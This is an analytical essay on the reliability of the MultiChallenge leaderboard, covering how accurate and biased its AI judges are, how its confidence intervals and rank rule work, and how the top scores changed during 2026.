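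Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the different labels) of the judges, at 0.637, compared with about 0.31 for always answering "yes". Most judges had the most trouble with partly satisfied constraints, which they marked "yes" more often than "partial".

Scale's judge has no "partial" option, which probably makes it agree with human raters more often. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, going from three grades to two raised agreement with human graders by about 20 points. But the judge and the human rater may still disagree on borderline answers, like the recipe with optional almonds, because each has to pass or fail them.

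*MCJudgeBench* also tested whether judges are consistent by having each one grade the same answers five times, with some randomness in its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 6.6 percent of the constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did so on 35 percent. Any two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro differed on 3.3 percent of the constraints. At that rate, regrading the 273 MultiChallenge answers would change about nine verdicts, though some of the changes would cancel out in the score. The rate may be lower for yes-or-no questions, which have one fewer possible verdict.

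The experiment closest to MultiChallenge is Scale's validation of the judge for *Audio MultiChallenge*. Gosai and colleagues had people grade answers by GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 1,712 criteria, and had six language models do the same. All six agreed well with the human raters, with kappa ranging from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for OpenAI's o4-mini. o4-mini, whose macro-F1 was 0.937, became the benchmark's judge. In the 2025 text experiment, GPT-4o's kappa comes to about 0.83 and its macro-F1 to about 0.92.

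These verdicts are on single criteria, however, and an answer has to meet all of its criteria, nearly four on average, to pass. If a judge is right on 95 percent of criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81 percent of the time. Some of those errors wouldn't change the result, because an answer that fails one criterion fails overall. The text benchmark doesn't have this problem because it has only one question per task.

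### The claimed gain of more than 5 points

Gupta and Siegel write that the judge's agreement with human raters rose by more than 5 percentage points over the "previous evaluation pipeline". They don't report the starting level of agreement, the number of answers, which models wrote them, or how many of the judge's errors were false passes and how many were false fails.

If agreement with human raters started at the 2025 level of 94 percent, the new judge agrees with them about 99 percent of the time. On the original 1,638 answers, disagreements would fall from about 99 to about 17. That would be remarkably high agreement, since people seldom agree with each other that often. The annotators of *IF-RewardBench* agreed on 92 percent of their first verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67, although many of their constraints were more subjective than Scale's questions.

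The starting level may instead have been lower because Scale measured it on newer models' answers. In 2025, GPT-4o wrongly failed 13 percent of the good answers and wrongly passed only 4 percent of the bad ones, so its agreement with human raters should fall as good answers become more common. If people passed 65 percent of the answers and GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, it would agree with them about 90 percent of the time. A gain of 5 points would then bring agreement to 95 percent. New kinds of failure that the rubric questions didn't anticipate could have lowered the starting level further.

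Both readings are inferences, but the second seems much more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro has graded well elsewhere, but not close to 99 percent. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 on 3,695 yes-or-no verdicts that people had reviewed. In *ResearchRubrics* its best result was 0.76. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models clear up unclear scientific requests over several turns, its kappas on the two main measures were 0.64 and 0.47, based on 80 cases. These figures show that Gemini's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to grade. Because grading a research report is harder than checking a recipe for cashews, they don't show how accurately it grades MultiChallenge responses.

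Gupta and Siegel credit the gain to the new judge, but the word "pipeline" could also cover the revised questions. If they compared the old judge on the old questions with Gemini on the revised ones, some of the gain comes from the revisions.

The number of answers also matters. A gain of 5 points means about 82 more correct verdicts on 1,638 answers, far too many to attribute to luck, but only five more on 100 answers. Suppose Gemini corrected seven of the old judge's mistakes and made two new ones. If two equally good judges differed on nine answers, the new one would be right on at least seven of them about 9 percent of the time. And if Scale tried several judges on the same sample and kept the best, luck probably contributed to the winner's result.

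*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) lists three questions about a judge that can't be answered without human labels or varied instructions: how often its verdicts are right, in which direction it errs, and whether its decisions depend on the instruction's wording. Gupta and Siegel's sentence answers part of the first question. The direction of the errors is hard to guess from other work. Most judges in *MCJudgeBench* were too generous with partly satisfied constraints, whereas three judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were stricter than human experts. Generosity would raise MultiChallenge scores, and strictness would lower them, most of all for the best models.

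I accept that Gemini 2.5 Pro agrees with people more often than the old judge did, since Scale measured this and it is plausible for a newer model. Its error rates remain unknown, so nobody outside Scale can correct the leaderboard for them. Separate counts of the good and bad answers that Gemini passed and failed would be enough for a first correction.

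## Experiments with different judges

Researchers often compare judges with one another instead of with human raters. They have two judges grade the same saved answers, so any difference between the scores comes from the judges, apart from small random changes in a judge's verdicts. This design measures leniency (how readily a judge passes an answer) but can't show which judge is right. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the scores, so a gap of 8 points means the judges disagreed on at least roughly 8 percent of the answers.

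### GPT-4o and o3-mini on MultiChallenge

OpenAI published an early comparison of judges in April 2025, in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. The announcement gives each model's MultiChallenge score twice, once with the default judge, GPT-4o, and once with o3-mini, a small model that reasons before it replies. OpenAI included the second score because, according to a footnote, GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores model responses".

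| Model | GPT-4o as judge | o3-mini as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high) | 44.9 | 52.9 | +8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8 | 50.1 | +6.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.9 | 50.2 | +10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 46.2 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8 | 42.2 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 39.9 | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3 | 25.6 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0 | 31.1 | +16.1 |

With o3-mini as the judge, every score rose, by 9 points on average, and two pairs of models changed places. GPT-4.1 nano went from 5.3 points behind GPT-4o mini to 5.5 points ahead. o3-mini passed GPT-4.5 by 0.1 points, which is less than a single task is worth. OpenAI's main claim in the announcement was that GPT-4.1 scored 10.5 points higher than GPT-4o, but the new judge reduced that gap to 6.3 points.

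OpenAI describes "swapping the grader", which suggests that both judges graded the same answers, but it doesn't say so. If the models wrote new answers for the second judge, chance explains part of the differences in scores. It can't explain much, though, because chance alone would have lowered some of the eight scores, and all of them went up.

According to OpenAI, o3-mini graded more accurately than GPT-4o on samples that its staff inspected, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples or a rate of agreement with people. The result for GPT-4.1 nano is hard to reconcile with Scale's own experiment, in which GPT-4o agreed with human raters 94 percent of the time. If GPT-4o did equally well on nano's answers, it was wrong about 6 percent of them. The two judges disagreed on at least 16 percent, so o3-mini must have been wrong about at least 10 percent. If o3-mini was right about nearly all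 of them, GPT-4o marked more than half of nano's good answers as failures, compared with 13 percent of the good answers in Scale's experiment. So either o3-mini was too lenient or GPT-4o graded this newer model's answers much less accurately than those of earlier models. Nobody has published the human verdicts on nano's answers that would show which is true.

### Three judges on ComplexIF

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with newer judges. It uses a new benchmark in the same format as MultiChallenge, with fixed conversations. In one half, programs check requirements such as the position of a keyword. The other half has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 yes-or-no questions each, about things such as tone or audience, and a response must satisfy all of them to pass. Programs answer about a fifth of these questions and a judge answers the rest. Unlike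 Scale's judge, this one is given the whole conversation.

Xu and colleagues saved the answers of 14 models and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B grade them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed.

| Tested model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
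| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.2 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 67.6 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 67.6 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 66.0 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 66.1 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.5 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.6 | 51.3 | 57.4 |
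| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Average | 68.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. A typical model's score varied by about 7 points depending on the judge, but the ranking hardly changed. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order, and all three judges ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first.

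The judges agreed less on individual questions. Any two gave the same verdict on 93 to 95 percent of the questions that went to a judge. About 90 percent of those verdicts were passes, so chance alone would produce about 85 percent agreement, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of questions, which would explain the stable ranking.

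That is less reassuring for MultiChallenge, which has only 273 questions. The spread of more than 20 points between the 14 models' scores also helped. Models with similar scores did change places when the judge changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked second with Claude as the judge, but fourth, behind both Gemini models, with either of the other judges. The top three models' scores in Scale's March 2026 ranking were about as close as those of Sonnet 4.6 and the two Gemini models.

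The 7-point differences also overstate how much the judges differ on a single question, because each answer has to satisfy several. If failures on different questions are independent, a judge that passes only about 1.5 percentage points more of the questions would raise the task score from 61.2 to 68.1. MultiChallenge has only one question per task, so the average difference of 9 points in OpenAI's table means the judges disagreed much more per question, probably because GPT-4o was a weaker judge than any of these three.

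Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, found a similar pattern when four judges graded saved answers from seven models on a company's internal benchmark. The same model came first with every judge, while some mid-ranked models moved by two places. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with its successor V3.1 as the judge lowered every score by 6 to 11 points. Tsymboi and colleagues also report MultiChallenge scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. These scores aren't strictly comparable with Scale's, although both judges are Gemini models.

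### Whether judges favour their own family

The new MultiChallenge judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, comes from the same developer as some of the models it grades. In the March ranking by Gupta and Siegel, Gemini 3 Pro came first, 2.3 points ahead of GPT-5.1 Thinking. A judge may give higher scores than deserved to its own answers (self-preference) or to answers from related models (family preference). This can happen even if the judge does not recognise which model wrote an answer, since related models may share a style or make the same mistakes.

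A judge that gives its own family the highest scores isn't necessarily biased, because that family may simply be the best. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how misleading this comparison can be. They had judges from four open-weight families choose the better of two answers, and described the average support that judge *j* gives to family *c* as

P(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + γ(*j*, *c*)

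Here *b* is how much better than average the family's answers are according to all the judges, and γ is the extra support that this particular judge gives this family. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families includes both *b* and γ. Comparing different judges' support for the same family cancels *b* and leaves only the preference, γ.

Judges supported answers from their own model family more than other judges supported the same family's answers. The difference was between 3.4 and 8.4 points for all four families, and was largest for Gemma, Google's open-weight family. It was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading, because some families gave stronger answers than others. By that comparison, the Qwen judge favoured its family, which had the strongest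 answers, by 16 points, and the Yi judge didn't favour its family, which had the weakest, at all.

On ComplexIF, Claude Opus 4.6 scored the three Claude models 7.6 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and the other eleven models 4.8 points higher. The difference looks like a preference for its own model family, but Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the questions, and Claude models may interpret them the way it does. Xu and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-OSS 120B favoured its own answers. It scored them 2.8 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored two unrelated weak models higher by just as much.

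In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested recent Gemini judges. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then each model ranked all eight anonymous answers and scored them from 0 to 5. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 0.68 places for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.24 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The effect persisted when the judges ranked answers without scoring criteria, when they saw the models' names, and when they graded simulated multi-turn consultations. However, the study compared each judge with the other judges rather than with doctors, so a judge that rightly valued something the others overlooked would also appear biased.

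The most direct evidence on Scale's judge comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text. It found relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively little in GPT-4o.

Other studies found that judges from some model families didn't favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and reports that GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to remove real differences in quality and found no significant preference for any of three model families.

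### Whether yes-or-no questions prevent it

In most of these experiments, the judge gave a ranking or a general score, which a bias toward a certain style could affect. Scale's judge answers one narrow question, such as whether a recipe contains cashews, so style shouldn't affect its answer.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this argument with 12 models that both wrote and judged answers. They chose tasks that a program can check, so the correct verdict was known. For each judge they calculated

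ratio = false-pass rate on its own answers / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

The false-pass rate is the share of failed requirements that the judge marks as met. The self-preference ratio is the judge's false-pass rate on its own answers divided by its rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the judge wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as those of unrelated models. The family-preference ratio replaces the judge's own answers with those of other models in its family.

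On IFEval, a set of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a self-preference ratio above 1, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. The ratios for models from the judge's own family ranged from 1.03 to 1.50. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge must decide whether a program would pass a given test, the effect was much larger for some judges. GPT-5's ratio was 20 for its own programs and 12 for those of a related model.

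Part of GPT-5's ratio may arise because a strong model's mistakes are subtle and hard for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was still about 5. Despite the high ratio, GPT-5 was right on 97 percent of the LiveCodeBench questions overall, but its errors were concentrated on its own programs.

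Narrow questions help, but they don't guarantee a fair judge. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with yes-or-no questions than when judges chose between two answers. In a separate analysis of medical conversations, self-preference was relatively low for questions about following instructions and higher for questions where "yes" means the answer did something wrong. Scale phrased its published question about nuts this way. Checking a recipe for cashews resembles the simple IFEval tasks, but checking whether a model has restored the right version of a long schedule takes more careful reading and may be closer to checking code.

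A more accurate judge isn't necessarily fairer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at high effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent, while its self-preference ratio rose from about 1.0 to 1.6. The ratios are too imprecise to establish an increase, but there was no sign of a decrease. Scale's reported gain in agreement with human raters therefore doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro scores all model families without bias.

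Using several judges reduces the problem. A majority vote of five judges from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to about 4. Scale's post mentions only one judge.

### What Gemini's lead shows

Gemini 3 Pro's first place in March is not by itself evidence of bias. Related models also do well without an AI judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came first with 48.4 percent in the half of ComplexIF that programs check. An OpenAI model now leads the MultiChallenge leaderboard, although Gemini is still the judge. This doesn't prove the judge is fair, since a good enough rival can win despite a bias.

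To create Gemini 3 Pro's whole 2.3-point lead over GPT-5.1 Thinking in March, a judge would have to wrongly pass Gemini's bad answers roughly 2.6 times as often as GPT-5.1's. This assumes that the models were equally good, with 36 percent of their answers bad, and that the judge passed 4 percent of GPT-5.1's bad answers (GPT-4o's overall rate in 2025), so it would have to pass about 10 percent of Gemini's. None of the family ratios on IFEval was that high, though two on LiveCodeBench were far higher. If the judge's usual false-pass rate were 10 percent instead of 4, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough. The ratio could be lower still if the judge also wrongly failed GPT-5.1's good answers more often than Gemini's.

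Scale could start by having judges from other developers regrade its saved answers. If the Gemini models did worse relative to their rivals under every other judge, that would suggest family preference, though it wouldn't prove that the other judges were right.

A conclusive test also needs human raters who don't know which model wrote each answer. They would identify the bad answers, and Scale could then count how many of those each judge passed. The second judge is necessary because Gemini's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. The comparison should leave out models from the second judge's developer. In this invented example, the second judge also misses Gemini's mistakes more often than other models' mistakes.

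| Share of bad answers passed | Gemini models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's judge | 8% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it is fair | 8% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, if it favours its family | 12% | 5% |

Scale should make the same comparison for good answers that each judge fails, since a judge can also favour models from its own family by grading other models more strictly.

The test would be affordable if the aim were only to detect a bias large enough to explain the lead in March. It would need roughly 260 bad answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between false-pass rates of 4 percent and 10 percent. Three Gemini models and three others would supply about that many among 1,638 total answers, the number Scale's raters graded in 2025. Detecting a difference between 4 percent and 6 percent would take about 19 models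 in each group, but a bias of that size would add only about 0.7 points to a Gemini model's score.

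## How precise the scores and ranks are

Even if the judge never made a mistake, chance would affect a MultiChallenge score. A model might do better or worse if Scale ran it again or had written a different set of tasks. The ± figures on the leaderboard are meant to express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the score. If someone repeated the whole measurement many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value.

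Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a test that models pass or fail task by task. For a pass rate *s* on *n* tasks, the interval is

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score tends to be from the true one. For a score of 59 percent on 273 tasks, the standard error is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 273), or 3.0 points, so the interval is ±5.8 points. If Scale still gives the four categories equal weight, the interval widens to about ±6.3 points, because the small categories then count for more. Yet the April 2026 leaderboard lists intervals as narrow as ±0.38.

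### New runs and new tasks

The formula gives the same margin, ±5.9, for two hypothetical models that should both score about 50. One always passes the same half of the tasks and fails the other half. The other has a 50 percent chance of passing each task on every attempt.

If Scale runs the first model again, the score doesn't move at all. Its uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of tasks, since another 273 might have included more of the kind it fails. The second model's score would change with every run, but it wouldn't matter which tasks Scale had written. Real models fall in between. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the uncertainty accordingly:

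total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Variance is the square of the standard error, apart from a factor for the number of tasks. Data variance comes from the choice of tasks. Prediction variance comes from the model answering the same task differently each time, and it is the only part that averaging several runs reduces.

Run-to-run variation is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a repeat test on these exact tasks would give the same score. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the candidate only has to know those. Anyone who reads a MultiChallenge score as a measure of how well a model handles conversations in general also needs to account for variation from the choice of tasks. Wang says it is incorrect to base confidence intervals on run-to-run variation alone, as the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of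 command-line work, did.

### How Scale seems to compute its intervals

Scale Labs describes the MultiChallenge ranges as 95% confidence intervals but doesn't explain how it calculates them. They can't come from the formula above, which depends only on the score and the number of tasks. That formula would give about ±5.8 for both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini Thinking, but Scale Labs lists them at 60.61±0.38 and 58.99±4.07. All 29 intervals in the April table are narrower than the formula would give.

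Part of the formula's ±5.8 is run-to-run variation, which Scale could have removed by averaging over enough runs. But in an example of Miller's, where the tasks' chances of being solved are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the choice of tasks accounts for a third of the variance. If the same share applied here, even an infinite number of runs would leave about ±3.4, nine times the narrowest printed interval.

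Scale's intervals for two other benchmarks do include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. On Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* page, 27 of 28 intervals are within 0.01 points of what the Wilson interval, a refinement of the same formula, gives for 452 conversations. The intervals on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page, for an exam of 2,500 difficult academic questions, fit the simple formula. For example, a score of 46.44 has an interval of ±1.96, exactly what the formula gives. The pages for all three benchmarks describe the ranking rule in nearly the same words, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that their intervals measure different things.

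Scale most likely ran each model on MultiChallenge a few times and based the interval on how much the total scores differed. A few scores give a very poor estimate of that spread. If Scale ran 29 equally variable models three times each, the widest interval would typically be about 12 times as wide as the narrowest by chance alone. The actual ratio is 11. With five runs each, the expected ratio would be only about 5. Three runs is still a guess, because some models' scores may really vary less than others'.

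Scale could get a much more precise estimate from the same runs by measuring how often the verdict on each task changes between them. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test in which every answer was a coin toss. Estimates from the five total scores and from the individual questions were both right on average, but the variance of the estimate was about 500 times larger when it came from the totals.

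The newest intervals are wider. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page lists 81.95±4.16 for GPT 6.1 Sol, 78.70±5.30 for Gemini 4 Argon and 75.52±4.05 for Muse Spark. These still don't match the formula, which would give ±4.6, ±4.9 and ±5.1.

### How Rank (Upper Bound) works

Scale doesn't rank models by score. Its rule, Rank (Upper Bound), takes three steps:

1. Add the ± figure to a model's score to get its upper bound.
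2. Count the models whose lower bound (their score minus their own ± figure) is higher than that.
3. Add one.

In the April table, OpenAI's o3 ranks 9th with a score of 56.62±3.32. Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking ranks 10th with 58.97±0.42, although its score is 2.35 points higher. The upper bounds are 59.94 for o3 and 59.39 for Opus.

| Model | Score | Lower bound | Above o3's 59.94? | Above Opus 4.5's 59.39? |
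|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 75.52±4.05 | 71.47 | yes | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.37±1.74 | 69.63 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 69.23±3.05 | 66.18 | yes | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.67±2.20 | 63.47 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 63.19±1.63 | 61.56 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 63.41±2.11 | 61.30 | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.39±0.46 | 60.93 | yes | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.61±0.38 | 60.23 | yes | yes |
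| o3-pro | 62.40±2.49 | 59.91 | no | yes |
| GPT-5 mini Thinking | 58.99±4.07 | 54.92 | no | no |
| Models counted | | | 8 | 9 |
| Rank | | | 9 | 10 |

The order depends on o3-pro, whose lower bound falls 0.03 points short of o3's upper bound. But o3 ranks as high as it does only because its interval is so wide. Changing one interval at a time, o3 would have ranked 12th with Opus's ±0.42, and Opus would have ranked 5th with o3's ±3.32. Under the ranking rule, uncertainty about a model's score is a reason not to place others above it. That is sensible when all the intervals are about equally wide, as they are when calculated from the number of tasks. With intervals calculated that way for every model, Opus would rank 3rd and o3 4th, in line with their scores.

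A rank also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. In February, o3 was 5th and Opus 6th. By April, both had dropped four places, with unchanged scores and intervals, because Scale had added four stronger models. Several models can also share a rank. The intervals of the latest top three all overlap, so all three rank 1st under the rule, although the *Leaderboards* page numbers them 1, 2 and 3.

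If the intervals were right, the rule would be stricter than necessary. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, as Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good, and the usual threshold is 0.05.) With intervals of ±5.8, two models would have to be almost 12 points apart before the rule separated them. Scale's narrow intervals have the opposite effect and let the rule separate models on much smaller gaps. The two faults don't cancel out, because the strict rule affects every pair in the same way, while the effect of the narrow intervals depends on which models happened to get them.

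### A category score from about 41 tasks

Category scores are even less precise. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published 41 tasks in versioned editing, the smallest category, so each task moves the category score by 2.44 points. Gupta and Siegel report a best score of 57.50 in this category, which matches 23 passes out of 40 but no whole number of passes out of 41. The update may have removed a task, or one answer may have gone ungraded.

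For 23 passes out of 40, the formula gives a margin of ±15.3 percentage points, or a range from 42 to 73 percent. Gupta and Siegel conclude that the best model still gets over 40 percent of such editing tasks wrong. That is true of these 40 tasks, but on new tasks of the same kind, the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 58 percent. The top score is also likely to be partly due to luck, because it is the best of about thirty.

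Their other figure for the category, an average of about 38.5 across all models, would still be uncertain by about ±9 points on Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty. It rests on far more answers, but every model answered the same 40 or so tasks. If those tasks happened to be unusually hard, all the scores are too low, and adding models doesn't correct this. Versioned editing is probably still the hardest category, given how far its average is below the others.

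This uncertainty also affects the total score. Versioned editing has 15 percent of the tasks, but if the four categories have equal weight and similar pass rates, it contributes about 36 percent of the total score's variance.

### Why the 2026 changes leave this in place

Suppose a model would score 65 percent if graded without errors. The interval around that score would be ±5.7 points. If GPT-4o graded the model with its 2025 error rates, correcting the score for those errors would leave an interval of about ±7 points. A better judge mainly removes the systematic error. It also reduces the uncertainty a little, but no judge can get the interval below ±5.7 points with one run on 273 tasks, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks Scale wrote.

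Clearer tasks make each verdict more meaningful and may reduce run-to-run variation by making models' answers steadier. But clear tasks still differ in difficulty. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if both models would repeat every answer exactly and the answer key is perfect, the difference means little, because the number right would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next.

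The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from some larger supply, but Scale's are not, because it chose tasks that older models tended to fail. The "true" score inside the interval is therefore the score a model would get on an endless supply of tasks made in the same way. The intervals don't show how well a model would do in ordinary conversations.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

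Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which of two models is better. All the models answer the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores but mostly leaves the difference between them unchanged. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the two models' verdicts on each task. In an invented example, model A scores 62.3 and model B scores 58.6.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
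| A passes | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| A fails | 20 | 83 | 103 |
| Total | 160 | 113 | 273 |

Treated as two independent samples, the scores give an interval of ±8.2 around A's lead of 3.7 points. The paired calculation uses only the 50 tasks on which the models differ, 30 in A's favour and 20 in B's:

1.96 × √(50 − (30 − 20)² / 273) / 273 = 0.051

The interval shrinks to ±5.1, at no cost. A's lead is still smaller than that, so it could be chance.

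Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that, when two models each answer every question once, the standard error of the paired difference between their scores is usually close to the standard error of a single score. By this rule of thumb, two models with one run each on MultiChallenge would need to be about 6 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. In 2025, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "significantly outperforming other LLMs", but it was 4.2 points ahead of o1-preview, and they reported no significance test.

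Small differences that seem to show a lack of progress also call for caution. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking differ by 0.22 points, the weight of a single inference memory task. Gupta and Siegel take this as a sign that GPT models have reached a plateau, but the newer model could be several points better, or somewhat worse, and still produce this result.

### What more tasks, runs and pairing would add

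Adding tasks reduces both kinds of uncertainty, but slowly, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the width would require four times as many tasks, which means adding 819. Annotators needed 74 minutes per task in 2025, so at that rate the new tasks would take about 1,000 hours, not including review.

Repeated runs are cheaper, and the first few help most. In Miller's example, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. For a score of 59 percent, the interval would narrow from ±5.8 with one run to ±4.8 with two, ±4.1 with four and ±3.4 at best. Miller advises against making a model's answers less random as a shortcut, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn run-to-run variation into variation between tasks, which rerunning cannot remove.

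Pairing and repeated runs work best together, because pairing removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks and averaging the runs removes the luck in the answers. Wang calculated the smallest significant gap between two typical models that score about 50 percent on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. The last column scales the results to the size of MultiChallenge.

| Comparison | Gap needed on HumanEval (points) | Scaled to 273 tasks (points) |
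|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one run | 11 | about 8 |
| Separate samples, many runs averaged | 8 | about 6 |
| Paired, one run | 8 | about 6 |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 2–4 | about 2–3 |

The scaled figures are rough because conversation tasks may behave differently from programming questions. Repeated runs could help even more when comparing closely related models. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the choice of questions added only about a sixth as much to the standard error as the variation in answers did. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking may be such a pair. If so, repeated runs could reveal a difference of a point or two between them.

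If Scale has already run every model several times, it has the data it needs for such comparisons. Readers can't make them because the leaderboard gives only total scores. Wang recommends that leaderboards release the result for every question, ideally from several runs, so outsiders can do the paired tests.

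## Leaderboard results before and after the update

In the March 2026 post, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 65.67, ahead of GPT-5.1 Thinking with 63.41 and GPT-5 Thinking with 63.19. Gupta and Siegel suggested that the best models might be approaching a limit. Their best-supported claim is that versioned editing was the hardest category. They also wrote that some model families had improved much more than others and that open-weight models were far behind.

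### Category scores

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in inference memory, at 81.96, and several other models scored above 70. In versioned editing, the best score was 57.50 and the average was about 38.5. According to Gupta and Siegel, models have improved most in inference memory and instruction retention, while self-coherence and versioned editing remain "stubbornly difficult". They don't give the earlier category scores that would show how large these improvements are.

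To illustrate how hard versioned editing is, they point out that its average score of 38.5 is lower than any score a top-ten model got in another category. This comparison is lopsided because the average includes the weak models and the top ten doesn't, but a fairer comparison also shows that versioned editing is harder. The 25 models that Scale Labs listed in February have an average total score of 53.1. If the 38.5 average covers the same models, they averaged about 58 in the other three categories (assuming each category has equal weight) or about 56 on the other tasks (assuming each task does). Their versioned editing average would then be 17 to 20 points lower than their average on the rest.

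Gemini 3 Pro, the leader, had uneven scores across categories. With 81.96 in inference memory and 65.67 overall, it must have averaged only about 60 in the other three categories if every category counts equally, or 54 if every task does.

### The supposed ceiling at 66

The top three scores were within 2.5 points of each other, and Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66 was "a soft ceiling for current approaches". On 25 March, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that mark, taking first place with 69.23 during the previous seven days. Scale may have listed that score before Gupta and Siegel's post came out. A day later, The Aggregate Digest reported 71.37 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

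| Date | Best listed model | Score | Lead over Kimi K2.5 (61.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.67 | 4.3 |
| By 25 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 69.23 | 7.8 |
| By 26 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.37 | 10.0 |
| April | Muse Spark | 75.52 | 14.1 |
| By October | GPT 6.1 Sol | 81.95 | 20.6 |

Each new leader beat the last by less than 7 points, and a difference between two models usually has to be about 6 points to be statistically significant. But the total rise of 16.3 points is too large to be due to chance, and the lowest failure rate on the leaderboard nearly halved, from 34 to 18 percent.

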